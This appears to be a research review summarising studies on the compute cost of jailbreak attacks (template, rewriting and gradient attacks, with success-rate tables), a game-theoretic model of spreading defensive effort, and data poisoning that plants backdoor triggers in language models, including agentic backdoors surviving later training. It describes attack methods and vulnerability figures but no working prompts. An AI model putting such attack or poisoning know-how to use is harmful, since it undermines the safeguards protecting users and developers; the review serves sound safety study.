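Most safety tests report how many attacks succeed within a fixed number of attempts, without accounting for how much computation each attempt takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, and computing gradients takes about 4NL more.

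They compared three kinds of attack on models with up to 8 billion parameters:

- A template attack puts the harmful request into a ready-made frame. Each attempt includes the target model's answer and the verdict of a judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that decides whether the attack worked.
- A rewriting attack adds the cost of another language model, which revises the request after each failure.
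- A gradient attack searches for text to add to the request. Each attempt includes a gradient computation and 128 trial runs on the target, as well as the answer and the verdict.

The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests that succeeded within ten attempts, followed by the average number of operations per request, in trillions, at which half of the requests had succeeded.

| Target model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient |
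|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before instruction and safety training | 100%, 9.2 | 100%, 11.2 | 100%, 59.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after the first stage of that training | 50%, 52.4 | 42%, not reached | 31%, not reached |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 90%, 25.7 | 79%, 72.4 | 54%, 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99%, 8.2 | 99%, 15.5 | 99%, 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94%, 22.8 | 97%, 38.9 | 73%, 399.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86%, 21.2 | 98%, 31.3 | 36%, not reached |
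| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 83%, 24.5 | 75%, 44.8 | 67%, 189.0 |

Counting operations changes which attack looks most dangerous. Rewriting succeeds most often against Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, but templates succeed on half of the requests with fewer operations. Against the untrained Tulu model, all three attacks always succeed, but the gradient attack uses 6.4 times as many operations as templates.

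The ranking of models can also depend on the attacker's budget. Under the rewriting attack, the ordinary Qwen3 4B is more robust at low budgets, while the version with extra safety training is more robust at higher ones. Under the gradient attack, the extra training makes the model easier to defeat at every budget. But for the Tulu models, counting operations does not change the ranking. The version from the first training stage is the most robust of those with safety training.

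Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected against gradient attacks than against templates. From Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B, the number of operations needed rises 20-fold for the gradient attack and only 2.8-fold for templates. But including the judge's operations distorts this comparison. By their formula, the judge accounts for about 99% of the operations in a template attempt on the small model and 90% on the large one. Each attempt therefore takes nearly the same number of operations on both models, and almost all of the 2.8-fold increase comes from needing more attempts. If the attacker read the answers instead of using a judge, each attempt would take about 14 times as many operations on the larger model.

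The absolute totals may also be unreliable. With the text lengths given in the paper, the judge alone would use about 29 trillion operations per attempt, more than the 9.2 trillion listed for half of the requests to succeed against the untrained Tulu model. Ratios between attacks are probably more reliable. In any case, the attacks need little computation. A full run of the gradient attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request.

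The operation count is the closest of these measurements to a theoretical budget, the attacker's size S_attack. But it covers only three known attacks with at most ten attempts, none of them adapted to a particular defense. The most efficient possible attack may need far fewer operations. The count also leaves out the work of inventing the templates.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also developed gradient attacks on one model and used them on another, Qwen3 8B. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests, and more computation barely raised this share. The attacker prepared its inputs without access to the target, as in a transferable attack, but the test involved only one target and no detector. The paper names two different source models, with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much computation the attacker saved.

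### Spreading a fixed defense budget

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, use a mathematical game to study what a defender gains from a larger budget. The attacker disguises a harmful request with a combination of techniques, such as role-play and metaphor. The defender divides a total effort c among the possible pairs of request and combination. If effort against one combination gives no protection against others, the attacker's success rate when both sides play optimally is

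1 − (c/M)·p,

where M is the number of combinations and p is the probability of the most common harmful request.

The formula is linear in c, so each additional unit of effort brings the same benefit, but that benefit shrinks as M grows. For example, with 50 techniques, one harmful request and a budget of 25 units, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time with single techniques, 98% with pairs (1,225 possible) and 99.9% with triples (19,600 possible).

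The assumption that protection never carries over is deliberately pessimistic. In an extended version of the game, answers can also become less useful to the attacker as the attacker combines more techniques. The budget c resembles the defender's size in the theory, but it isn't measured in units of computation, so the game gives no estimate of how much computation a given defense would need.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor takes

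Language models are trained mostly on web text, which outsiders can influence. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, but controlling a fixed share becomes harder as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents.

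"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports experiments on 72 models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. Because larger models were trained on more text, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest on its standard dataset.

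The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach a model a hidden action. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded. The amount of clean data may matter little because clean examples lack the trigger and so do not contradict what the poisoned ones teach.

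The number of poisoned documents corresponds roughly to the number of replaced examples in Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's theorem, whose square-root bound would grow almost fivefold between these standard datasets. The theorem gives an upper bound, so the constant number of poisoned documents does not contradict it. The theorem also applies only to failures that already occur with constant probability after clean training, which excludes reactions to a secret trigger.

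In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and whether more complex behavior needs more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues had tested neither. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models on partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. The table gives success rates from single training runs with one type of trigger, and a dash marks combinations without a result.

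| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | – |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | – | 20.8% | – |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | – | 1.4% | 0.8% | 20.0% |

These numbers are too noisy to show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. Three runs of the largest model with about 500,000 documents gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. A second type of trigger was much more effective, with an average success rate of 92.7% for the largest model with that many documents, but 250 documents again gave 0% at all three model sizes. The earlier study's figure of 250 therefore does not hold for this attack. Both the behavior and the later training differ from those in the earlier study, so it is unclear which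 one makes the attack harder.

With the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, larger models were more vulnerable. The second trigger succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect models much larger than theirs to be at least as vulnerable, but they have not tested any.

### Damage to overall quality

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predict clean text when a share ε of their training data is poisoned. The damage grew approximately as ε^a, so an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has to poison a given share of the data instead of a fixed number of documents. This is consistent with the guarantees for learning from partly poisoned data, which limit only a model's overall error.

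The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues prove that a simple smooth model of training would give a = 2. If the training objective changes smoothly with ε, the best parameters shift in proportion to ε. The error on clean text is lowest without poison and, near that minimum, rises with the square of the shift, so doubling the poisoned share would quadruple the damage.

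To explain other exponents relating damage to the poisoned share, Halder and colleagues analyze a form of linear regression in which a few rare examples have very large values. The learner limits the influence of any one example. A higher limit preserves more information from rare clean examples but also gives poisoned ones more influence. If the probability of a value above t falls as t^(−q), the best limit gives an exponent of q/(q + 2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. For q = 4, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so halving the poisoned share would reduce the damage by 37% in the first case and 65% in the second. They hypothesize that stopping training after a finite time has a similar limiting effect in language models.
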